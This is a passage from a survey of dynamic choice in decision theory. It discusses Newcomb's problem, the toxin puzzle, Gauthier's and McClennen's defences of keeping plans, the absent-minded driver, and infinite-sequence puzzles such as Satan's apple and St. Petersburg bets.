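So she is dynamically inconsistent, although her tastes never change and she learns nothing unexpected. Her preference reverses because she can influence the forecast at the earlier time but not the later one. An evidential chooser prefers one box at both times.

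Some of Gardner's readers reasoned like the causal chooser. If the predictor hadn't yet made the forecast when they began thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box. Otherwise they would take both. A few hoped to settle on one box and then change their minds at the last minute, but Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor.

A causal theorist can accept that it is worth preparing for the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* concludes that the problem raises only two questions, what to commit to beforehand and what to do in the moment, and that there is no deep puzzle. Economists have long studied the same pattern in central banking. A central bank wants the public to expect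 low inflation, but once people have agreed wages on that basis, it may be tempted to let prices rise faster. The public's expectation corresponds to the predictor's forecast.

This describes the causal chooser's position well. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks one-boxing is also right in the moment, and it assumes that she could have committed herself earlier. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor who made the forecast before the chooser was born. Nothing she does can influence the forecast, so a causal chooser never has a reason to bind herself. She takes both boxes and almost certainly gets only $1,000.

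### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis took up the obvious taunt that two-boxers would be rich if they were so smart.

Lewis replies that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. He says there was no million in the box when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded."

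*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but didn't become rich by buying the ticket. Most one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, whereas most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. Among people with the same amount in the opaque box, those who take both boxes always end up $1,000 ahead. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, had made a similar point. One-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups, when they should compare what one person would get from each choice.

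The evidentialist answers that this begs the question. She thinks an act known to go with a million dollars is the rational act, so the predictor is rewarding rationality. Lewis accepted that her position is consistent. He tried to imagine a predictor who leaves a million only for people about to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT, but no such predictor is possible. Whichever choice earned the million would be strong evidence of the million, and so would be rational by EDT. An evidentialist can therefore deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

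Meacham finds the reply about irrationality unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent and gives no independent reason to ignore the one-boxers' wealth. A better reply would be to describe a case in which people who follow EDT can also expect to end up poor. Frank Arntzenius described one in 2008, involving bets on the Yankees, but Gibbard and Harper had already described another.

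### When both boxes are transparent

Suppose the second box is transparent too, so that the chooser can see whether it holds the million before she decides. If it does, she can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the second. If it doesn't, she can have $1,000 or nothing. Her choice no longer gives her evidence about what is in the box, so under both EDT and CDT she should take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor will probably foresee this and leave the second box empty. Someone who would take only the second box whatever she saw would probably see a million dollars in it.

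This doesn't contradict Lewis's proof, which was about what an evidentialist believes when she chooses. Before she looks, she can foresee that her rule will probably make her poor.

A plan for this problem must say what she will do if she sees the million and what she will do if she sees an empty box, so there are four plans. If she planned to take both boxes on seeing the million but only one on seeing the empty box, no forecast could be correct, so the set-up excludes anyone with that plan. If she planned to take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing the empty box, either forecast would be correct, and Meacham supposes that the predictor would then be stingy and leave the box empty. The other two plans are to take one box or to take both, whatever she sees.

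The proof that act-by-act choice carries out the best plan gave each observation the same probability under every plan. Here the probability depends on the plan, so the value of plan f, judged by EDT beforehand, is

V(f) = Σₛ P(s | f) · EU(f(s) | s)

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, always taking one box yields an average of $990,000 and always taking both yields $11,000, the same as when the box is opaque.

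Whether or not she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. But planning to take both makes her much less likely to see the million, so choosing the better act in each case leaves her with a much smaller expected total.

CDT's indifference to evidence can't be the whole explanation for the two-boxer's poverty if someone who follows EDT ends up equally poor once she can see inside the box, though it is the natural explanation when the box is opaque. In both the opaque and transparent versions, the plan that does best beforehand prescribes an act that the causal chooser will reject when the time comes. In the transparent version, the evidential chooser will reject it too.

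The evidential chooser can avoid this by binding herself to one box before she looks. She can also pay not to look. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to show her the contents of the opaque box unless she pays £100,000, and under EDT she should pay. If she saw inside, she would take both boxes, which is evidence that the opaque one is empty. With the dollar prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, she would pay up to $979,000 to stay ignorant, the same sum the causal chooser would pay to be bound before the forecast. Good's theorem that free information never hurts therefore fails for her. The evidential chooser would bind herself even after the predictor had filled the box, provided she hadn't looked, but the causal chooser would do so only while she could still influence the forecast.

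Most supporters of either theory accept that she should take both boxes when she can see inside them, though supporters of functional decision theory, a more recent rival, would take one. Pruss (2025) uses the transparent version to argue that one-boxing is unstable even when the box is opaque. A chooser who discovers that she is firmly committed to one-boxing can infer that the million is almost certainly there, and then seems to have every reason to take the extra $1,000. An evidentialist could reply, as Lewis remarked in defence of his proof, that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what she will do. But that reply won't help a chooser who can see the million. To carry out the plan that led the predictor to put it there, she must leave $1,000 behind, even though taking it could no longer cost her anything.

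## Keeping to a plan after its reward is secured, 1983 to 1994

In the 1980s several philosophers argued that a person's earlier plan can give her a reason to pass up a gain like that extra $1,000. In most of their cases, someone benefits from being ready to do something unpleasant later, and receives the benefit before the time comes to do it.

### The toxin and the desert

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will reach her account hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to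 change her mind.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a similar case about a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at night. She can't pay the only other driver nearby, but she promises a large reward if the driver takes her home. She can't lie convincingly, and she never does what she expects to be worse for her. Once she is home, paying would be a pure loss, so she knows that she wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves her there.

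Neither case includes a full set of payoffs. Suppose a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, being rescued is worth $1 million to the traveller, and she promises the driver $10,000. The branches of the two trees then end in the following payoffs, in thousands of dollars.

| Case | First fork | Her later choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | The scanner detects the intention | Drink | 990 |
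| Toxin | The scanner detects the intention | Don't drink | 1,000 |
| Toxin | The scanner detects no intention | Drink | −10 |
| Toxin | The scanner detects no intention | Don't drink | 0 |
| Desert | The driver takes her home | Pay | 990 |
| Desert | The driver takes her home | Keep the money | 1,000 |
| Desert | The driver leaves her | None | 0 |

The outcome at the first fork depends on what she is disposed to do at the second, so the proof that choosing act by act carries out the best plan does not apply. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would take 1,000 over 990 and concludes that she will get nothing. CDT and EDT agree about the later choice because by then she knows that she is rich or safe, just as the chooser with two transparent boxes can see the million.

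The driver doesn't need to be an especially good judge of character. If drivers read travellers correctly with probability r, planning to pay is worth 990r and planning to keep the money is worth 1,000(1 − r), so planning to pay is better whenever r is above about 50.3%.

### Whether she can form the intention

At first, Kavka's chooser expects to collect the million without drinking the toxin. Then she realises that if this is still her plan at midnight, she won't intend to drink. She considers intending to drink now and changing her mind after midnight, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink, only to form the intention. Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or signing an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party in that case. The contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

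Kavka thinks she has difficulty because an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. If it were a command to oneself, she could simply issue it at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Beliefs are similar, since a prize for believing that it is raining would not be evidence of rain.

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide agreement that ordinary rational people couldn't form this intention just by deciding to, and names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. Whether she can intend to drink is a psychological question, separate from the normative question of whether she should drink once she has the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a superstitious person might find the intention easy to form, because she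 fears a jinx if she takes the money and doesn't drink. She would win the million, but that wouldn't show that drinking was sensible.

The two questions are linked for someone who sees her situation clearly. If she can intend only what she thinks she will have good enough reason to do, she can win the money only if she thinks drinking will be rational. Gauthier accepts this link and tries to show drinking is rational.

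### Gauthier's test

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts with a story adapted from the philosopher David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week or so apart, and each would do better if they harvested together. The one whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so she would gain nothing by returning her neighbour's help. Her neighbour realises this and doesn't help her, so both harvest alone.

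Gauthier rejects the suggestion that she has done as well as a rational person could. He argues that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that being weak does. A rational person chooses among the acts she is capable of, and helping her neighbour is one of them. He concludes that if good reasoning about how to make her life go well predictably makes it go worse, she has misunderstood what her reasons are.

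In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier had argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the person could expect to be best for her. On this view, drinking the toxin is rational, because being disposed to drink it after forming the intention is worth 990 and being disposed not to is worth nothing. Gauthier had used similar reasoning to defend nuclear deterrence, arguing that if it is rational to threaten retaliation, it is rational to retaliate when the threat fails.

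The 1994 paper withdraws that conclusion. On its account, someone who has made a commitment should compare how well she expects her life to go if she carries it out with how well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment. She should carry it out if doing so is at least as good. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

The comparison is with making no commitment, not with the best commitment she could have made. Suppose she offers $100 for something worth $100 to her and then finds that the seller would have taken $50. She should still pay. If she broke every bargain whose price she later thought excessive, sellers who knew this would refuse to deal with her.

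Drinking the toxin passes the test, because it leaves her with 990 and she would have had nothing if she hadn't intended to drink. The traveller should pay the driver for the same reason. Gauthier grants that many people think it mad to drink, but he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

A failed threat does not pass Gauthier's test, because carrying it out would leave the person who made it worse off than if she had never made it. In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop helping, and the other threatens to let the lane fall apart if he does. Suppose that shared upkeep is worth 3 to her, maintaining the lane alone is worth 2, and having no usable lane is worth 0. If her neighbour ignores the threat, carrying it out leaves her with 0. If she had never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone and got 2.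 So she should not carry it out, and since she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make it.

This may leave her worse off. If a sincere threat had a 90% chance of working, it would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, which is more than 2. Gauthier justifies treating threats and promises differently by pointing to what she learns between making the commitment and having to act on it. If a threat fails, she learns that making it was a mistake, but she learns no such thing about a promise that gets her the help she wanted.

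The test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, the chooser would have 5 without her neighbour's help. If she is helped and returns the help, she ends up with 8 if she is lucky, which has a probability of 0.8, and with 0 if she isn't, so a promise to return the help is worth 6.4 to her in advance. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so by the test she should break it. Her neighbour would get 10 if she were certain to return the help, but can expect only 8 if she will return it only when lucky. The neighbour gets 9 by not helping, and so doesn't help her.

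Gauthier relaxes the test by applying it to whole policies. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. In that case it should retaliate. Carrying out a threat still fails the relaxed test if doing so would be catastrophic, because the loss would exceed everything the policy could have gained. Carrying out a single plan also fails if all its benefits depended on a chance outcome that didn't occur. Gauthier admits that no account of rational choice can guarantee that someone's life will go best as judged at every moment.

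### Parfit's objection

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, completed in 1994, Parfit (2001) agrees that it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy, or even temporarily insane, if others will respond in a useful way. He denies that this makes the resulting acts rational, because the disposition brings the benefit and the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects." On this view, intending to drink the toxin wins the million, and drinking it contributes nothing.

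Parfit also asks when the disposition has to be useful. Trustworthiness helps someone while she is negotiating an agreement. Once she has what she wanted, she would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break her promise. If an act is rational only when the disposition behind it is useful at the time of acting, the traveller should keep her money.

Suppose instead that a disposition need only have made a person's life better overall. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom makes threats with a bomb. The other has made herself ignore all threats, which once saved her life. Now a rescue party has just landed, and her companion threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. She would have died long ago without her disposition, so it has still made her life better overall. Under this condition, it seems rational for her to keep the coconut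 and die. Parfit was answering a different paper by Gauthier, but the 1994 test appears to give the same result when applied to her policy of ignoring threats.

Gauthier could say that she may abandon the policy now that it has become harmful. But then it is hard to see why the chooser in the toxin case can't abandon her intention to drink once the million is in her account and drinking would only make her ill.

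A further difficulty is that a belief can be useful without being true. Parfit supposes that a demon rewards people for believing that, to act rationally, they must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. The reward would not make the belief true. Similarly, people might benefit from believing that drinking the toxin is rational even if it isn't.

Gauthier answers this comparison by denying that acts have a standard like truth, which applies to beliefs however anyone reasons. On his view, the right way to deliberate is whichever way best serves the person's aim, and a rational act is one that such deliberation would select. This position is coherent, but the fact that a way of deliberating is useful over a whole life seems a poor reason to die for a coconut, so it needs further argument to count as a reason for being ill.

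### McClennen and the principle of separability

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice by rejecting separability, a version of Hammond's premise that only the part of the tree still ahead matters. Lotito sets it out precisely. Take any decision tree, and any choice point n in it. Now imagine a new tree that begins at n and has all the same choices, chances and outcomes from there on, but no past and no other branches that the chooser might have reached. Separability requires that

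a continuation from n is acceptable in the original tree if and only if the same continuation is acceptable in the new tree.

For the traveller, the new tree begins when she is at home with her money. A driver who has not rescued her, and to whom she has promised nothing, asks her for $10,000, and she would refuse. By separability, she should also refuse the driver who brought her back from the desert. A resolute chooser can refuse the first driver and pay the second, because paying the second completes a plan that she adopted for good reasons.

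McClennen developed the idea mainly for people who don't maximise expected utility. In one of his examples, which Lotito works through, someone prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Like the Allais preferences, these violate independence. She must choose between two options:

- The first gives her a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1.
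- The second gives her a 66% chance of nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a further choice, between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500.

Her favourite plan is to take the second option and then gamble, which gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. A naive chooser sets out to do this, but takes the certain $2,400 if she gets to choose. She ends up with a 34% chance of $2,400 and otherwise nothing, which is a dollar less in each case than the first option would have given her. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the first option. Only the resolute chooser follows the plan and gets the prospect that all three ranked highest.

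The sophisticated chooser does worse by her own ranking, and McClennen relies on this in defending resoluteness. He complains in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) that the standard theory makes people settle for second best. Its defenders can advise her to bind herself where possible, but binding often has drawbacks. Gauthier imagines the chooser in the toxin case strapped to a couch all night, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Even if a million dollars would be worth that, she would surely do better to make up her mind to drink the toxin and sleep in her own bed.

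According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen thinks a plan must be defensible both when a person makes it and when she acts on it. Her later self has a reason to follow the plan because coordinating her choices saves resources that she values at both times. This argument works well for the retirement saver whose scheme penalises withdrawals. She would rather not lose money to a penalty either before or after payday, so her earlier and later selves could both gain from a cheaper way of cooperating.

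It is less convincing for the toxin. On the afternoon itself, the chooser already has the million and can save nothing by drinking. McClennen can reply that someone who reasons like this would never have received the money. That is true, but a critic can answer as Lewis answered the one-boxers, that the billionaire was rewarding a readiness to act irrationally. Parfit likewise thinks it no objection to a theory of rationality that irrationality sometimes pays. (Brian Hedden later went further and denied that earlier plans have any authority over later choices.)

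*Connections*, a chapter near the end of McClennen's 1990 book, describes the preceding argument as a solution to "a very specific problem", that of agents whose evaluations don't fit expected utility. Someone who gives up $2,400 for a gamble may win $2,500 and can reasonably think the gamble serves her ends, but someone who drinks the toxin after being paid is worse off however things turn out. So a person could accept resolute choice in the first case and reject it in the second, although McClennen defends drinking.

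Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, separates the question of whether people can be resolute from whether resoluteness is rational. Someone may plan to drink moderately and then stop, but arrange for outside help because she doubts her willpower. She has adopted the resolute chooser's plan without relying on resoluteness to carry it out. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes McClennen's view that weakness of will is a "sign of imperfect rationality". If so, her need for help is a failing in her and not an argument against the plan. But being unable to break a resolution wouldn't make it rational to keep it. Parfit makes this point about the islander, whose death would be no more rational if she were unable to hand over the coconut.

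### Bratman on reconsidering

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives plans a more modest role. People plan so they can coordinate with others and pursue projects that take time. They couldn't do this if they reconsidered every decision whenever they had a chance to act, so they should be reluctant to reconsider a settled intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as holding that there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it.

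The philosopher John Broome's version of the story of Abraham shows why keeping to a plan might help. God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, and they are not equally good. Abraham could reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he could reasonably turn back. But setting out and then turning back is worse than staying at home, because by then the trust between father and son has been damaged. Someone who sticks to a plan when nothing new counts against it will avoid this outcome.

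Bratman later added the condition that, before abandoning a plan, a person should consider whether she will regret doing so when the plan is over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down permanently. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking. Yet the highest settings are so painful that he would rather be at zero, even without the fortune. If he plans to stop at a comfortable setting and then takes one more step because he prefers it, he will keep going for the same reason and regret it. He therefore has reason to keep to his plan.

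In this case the plan's reward still lies ahead, so the objection to Gauthier and McClennen doesn't arise. But the plan may not be what matters. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman give the example of someone who surfs the web when she has an important memo to write. One more second online will never determine whether she finishes, but she must stop in time to finish, whether or not she has planned when to stop. Similarly, the self-torturer needs to stop at a tolerable setting, and he could do so without choosing it in advance. Bratman accepts that regret is sometimes misguided, and has since suggested that a rational planner may be under pressure to change her preferences so that she need not act against them.

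The regret condition doesn't support drinking the toxin. If the chooser doesn't drink it, she will be healthy and a million dollars richer that evening, with nothing to regret. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle. Bratman's approach spares her a pointless illness, but if she knows she will reason this way, she can't form the intention that would win her the money. The traveller has the same problem. Once home, she wouldn't regret keeping her $10,000, and a driver who could tell this would leave her in the desert.

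## Forgetful choosers and endless sequences of offers, 1997 to 2014

The traveller in the desert and the chooser facing Newcomb's boxes both lose out because someone else can predict what they will do. But even without a predictor, someone who chooses the best act at each step can fail to carry out the best plan. The proof that act-by-act choice does carry it out assumed that the chooser remembers what she has done and makes only finitely many choices. From 1997, economists and philosophers worked out what can happen when either assumption fails.

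### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe someone in a bar planning her drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to her, she must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

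Her plan must therefore prescribe the same thing at both exits. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. She can do better by leaving it to chance, for example by tossing a coin at each exit, which is worth 1.25. If she continues with probability p each time, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

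This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose she is following that plan and comes to an exit. She always knew that this would happen, and her tastes are the same as they were in the bar. On every three trips she can expect to reach the first exit three times and the second exit twice, so she gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. If she considers continuing with some new probability p, both here and at any exit still to come, the value is

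0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (p + 4(1 − p))

This has a maximum of 1.8, when p is 1/3. Keeping to 2/3 is worth only 1.6, so she seems to have a reason to abandon the plan she has just made.

She couldn't settle on 1/3 either. If she followed that plan, she would reach the second exit less often, so she would be more confident of being at the first, and the same calculation would then give 1/2. The only probability of continuing that she would never want to revise is 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 she could have had.

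Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because two sensible principles conflict. One is that a person shouldn't revise a plan if neither her information nor her preferences have changed. The other is that she should always maximise expected utility given what she now believes.

### Controlling one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. The calculation that favoured 1/3 let her, if she was at the first exit, change what she would do at the second as well. Suppose instead that she takes it as fixed that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whichever one that is:

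Leave now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now: 0.6 × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

The match arises because a tiny change in p neither raises nor lowers the value of the best plan. The effect of such a change is the sum of the effects of making it at each exit alone, and the driver's beliefs weight the two exits in the same proportion. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved, partly thanks to discussions with Aumann, that the best plan always passes this test if the chooser's beliefs match how often she would reach each choice point.

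A plan can pass the test without being good. Suppose someone must choose left or right twice, and will have forgotten her first choice by the time she makes the second. She gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and nothing for one of each. Whichever way she expects to go on the other occasion, she does best to go the same way on this one. The plan to go left both times therefore passes the test, along with the better plan to go right both times.

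The reply also depends on her being able to randomise. If she can't, her best plan is always to continue. But if she plans to continue, then on reaching an exit she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If she plans always to leave, any exit she reaches must be the first, and she would do better to continue this once and leave at the next, so neither plan is stable. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), a response to critics, says that the paradox appears at full strength in this version, since being rational doesn't guarantee the ability to randomise.

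They also ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when she expects to face an identical situation later. If she decides to leave at this exit, that seems to be evidence that she would leave at the other. This is the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory, with a forgetful person in place of the predictor. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls a plan that passes the test a "CDT equilibrium", because the driver's choice at one exit doesn't cause her choice at the other. The paper proves that every such game has at least one.

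Wei Dai's essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why the driver doesn't simply work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out. That would be simpler than the test, would never leave her with an inferior plan, and would work without randomising. This is good advice for the driver, who can find the best plan with three lines of algebra, but in larger problems the best plan can be very hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that even deciding whether some plan reaches a target value or every plan falls short of it by a fixed margin is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper therefore treats CDT equilibrium as a more practical goal.

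### What she should believe at an exit

The 0.6 is open to dispute. Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox arises only for people who take one side in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers an earlier waking. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of such wakings follow heads, while "halfers" think she should still give it 1/2.

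The driver's 0.6 comes from counting arrivals, as a thirder would. It makes the drive seem worth 1.6 whenever she reaches an exit, though it was worth 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that, at an exit, she would turn down an offer she would have thought fair before setting off. A halfer would divide the probability of each whole trip among the exits on it, which keeps the drive's value at 4/3 throughout.

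But Piccione and Rubinstein describe a different problem for halfers. Suppose a coin toss sends a driver down a road with one exit or a road with two. At each exit someone offers her a bet that wins her $1.10 if she is on the one-exit road and loses her $1 if she is on the two-exit road. A halfer thinks each road equally likely, so she expects to gain five cents and accepts. On the two-exit road she accepts twice and loses $2. She therefore loses an average of 45 cents a trip, though every offer was favourable by her own estimate.

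A forgetful person can also value the same thing differently once she has set off without making a mistake. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the journey goes all the way to the end, which has a probability of 1/4. At the start the ticket is worth only $25, so it is a bad buy. But half of all journeys end after the first intersection, and only those that reach a second can win. If the passenger buys a ticket at each intersection, she has two tickets on every journey that might win. She loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time and wins $140 the rest of the time, for an average gain of $5.

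So the driver's valuation of her plan can change without giving her a reason to leave it. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also concludes that she only appears to be in danger of reneging. But this depends on exactly what she knows. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board changes how her information is divided between the exits and finds a case in which the best plan fails the test.

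### Satan's Apple

A chooser with a perfect memory can face the same kind of trouble if the offers never run out. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. Eve wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

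Meacham assigns numbers to the example. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and the value of each piece to her equals its fraction of the apple. Expulsion has a value of −10. Taking only the first n pieces is therefore worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, while taking them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan suggests that she consider the pieces one at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can have the first piece without being expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra apple. Either way, taking the first piece leaves her better off by a half. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, and if she follows it each time, she takes the whole apple and is expelled from the Garden.

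Eve may know exactly what Satan will offer and how she will respond, so she isn't making the mistake of the bettor who ignored a bet she already held. Arntzenius and colleagues contrast her with a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. Every evening he accepts another day in Hell, so he never reaches Heaven. He goes wrong by failing to consider which later deals he will accept, whereas Eve has considered this and taking the next piece is still her better option.

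What Eve should do depends on whether she chooses all at once or in sequence. If she makes a single choice, her options are whole sets of pieces, and taking them all is clearly a bad option. Satan's argument seems persuasive because it works when there are finitely many options. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and her green trousers improve every combination of shoes and shirt. Some outfit must be best, and it must include the green trousers, since adding them would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best set, because whatever finite number of pieces she picks, one more would be better. She can only choose a large number and accept that a larger one would have been better.

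Satan can offer all the pieces within two minutes if he halves the delay before each new one. If Eve can bind herself at the start to taking only the first million, she is in much the same position as if she were choosing all at once, and she keeps both the Garden and nearly all the apple.

Now suppose she can't bind herself. If she believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. That influence would have to be extraordinarily reliable, because if she had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many. If she believes instead that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece.

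Resolving to stop at a million pieces wouldn't help her, because she can change her mind when the next piece arrives, and taking it is still better than refusing it. She also can't reason backwards from the last piece, because there isn't one.

To make this easier to accept, the paper replaces Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles. Each cares only about her interests and decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37, and every other adviser should likewise tell her to take theirs. If the advisers think alike, an evidential decision theorist would treat adviser 37's refusal as evidence that the others will refuse too, and so as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

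### Trouble in St. Petersburg

The same paper describes a betting version of the problem, which it credits to Vann McGee. On a street in St. Petersburg, a man named Ivan offers to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before tossing it, he offers an endless list of bets. These are the first four, with the probability of each result in brackets.

| Bet | First tails on toss 1 (1/2) | On toss 2 (1/4) | On toss 3 (1/8) | On toss 4 (1/16) | Average gain |
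|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | 0 | 0 | $0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −$10 | +$21 | 0 | $0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |

The first bet also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Each later loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and each later gain is twice the previous gain plus $3. The second bet's average gain is 9/4 − 4/2, or 25 cents. The average halves with each later bet but stays above zero, so every bet is favourable to someone whose utility is linear in money.

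The columns show that a bettor who has taken every bet loses exactly $1 whatever happens, so Ivan doesn't need to toss the coin. If the first tails comes on toss 1, she wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, she wins $9 and loses $10. If it comes on toss 4, she wins $45 but loses $46 on the fifth bet.

For any finite number of bets, the average of the total equals the total of the averages. Here the two come apart. If Xₙ is the gain from bet n, then

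E(X₁) + E(X₂) + E(X₃) + … = 1.50 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

E(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + …) = −1

To see where the missing $3 goes, suppose she takes only the first ten bets. She loses $1 if the first tails comes on any of the first nine tosses, which has a probability of 511/512. If it comes on the tenth, which has a probability of 1/1,024, she wins $3,069, because she hasn't taken the eleventh bet that would cancel this gain. If it comes later, she neither wins nor loses anything. Her average gain is almost $2, but she can gain only by winning the $3,069.

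Taking the eleventh bet cancels that prize and replaces it with one about twice as large and half as likely. If she takes any finite number of bets, the remaining prize adds nearly $3 to her average. But if she takes them all, a later bet cancels each prize, and only the loss of $1 is left.

If she must decide on all the bets at once, she should take some finite number of them. As with the apple, taking more is always better, so no number is best. Some infinite sets of bets, such as all the odd-numbered ones, have no defined average. If Ivan offers the bets in sequence, and she can't bind herself and thinks her present choice has no influence on the rest, she is in Eve's position and will lose her dollar.

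The usual way to avoid this result is to require that a rational person's utilities have an upper limit, so that the prizes can't keep doubling in value. Arntzenius and colleagues resist this requirement by imagining a Methuselah who says that any chance of a longer life, however slim, would be worth more to him than a dollar if it offered enough extra years. This preference seems coherent, but it requires unlimited utility.

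Some strange results would remain even with a limit. If Ivan sold shares in his bets to an endless crowd, so that nobody risked more than $1, each person would still have a favourable bet and Ivan would still make a dollar for certain. Infinite crowds can produce certain gains even without gambling. If friends numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on stand in a line, and each friend n hands $n to the friend before, everyone ends up $1 richer.

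### Two tickets and a lost memory

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a sure loss from only two offers, although the amounts at stake have no upper limit. Somebody draws the values of two lottery tickets, A and B, from the powers of two ($1, $2, $4 and so on). Whatever A is worth, B is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that B is always worth $2 if A is worth $1. The same is true with A and B exchanged. So anyone who learns the value of either ticket expects the other to be worth at least a seventh more.

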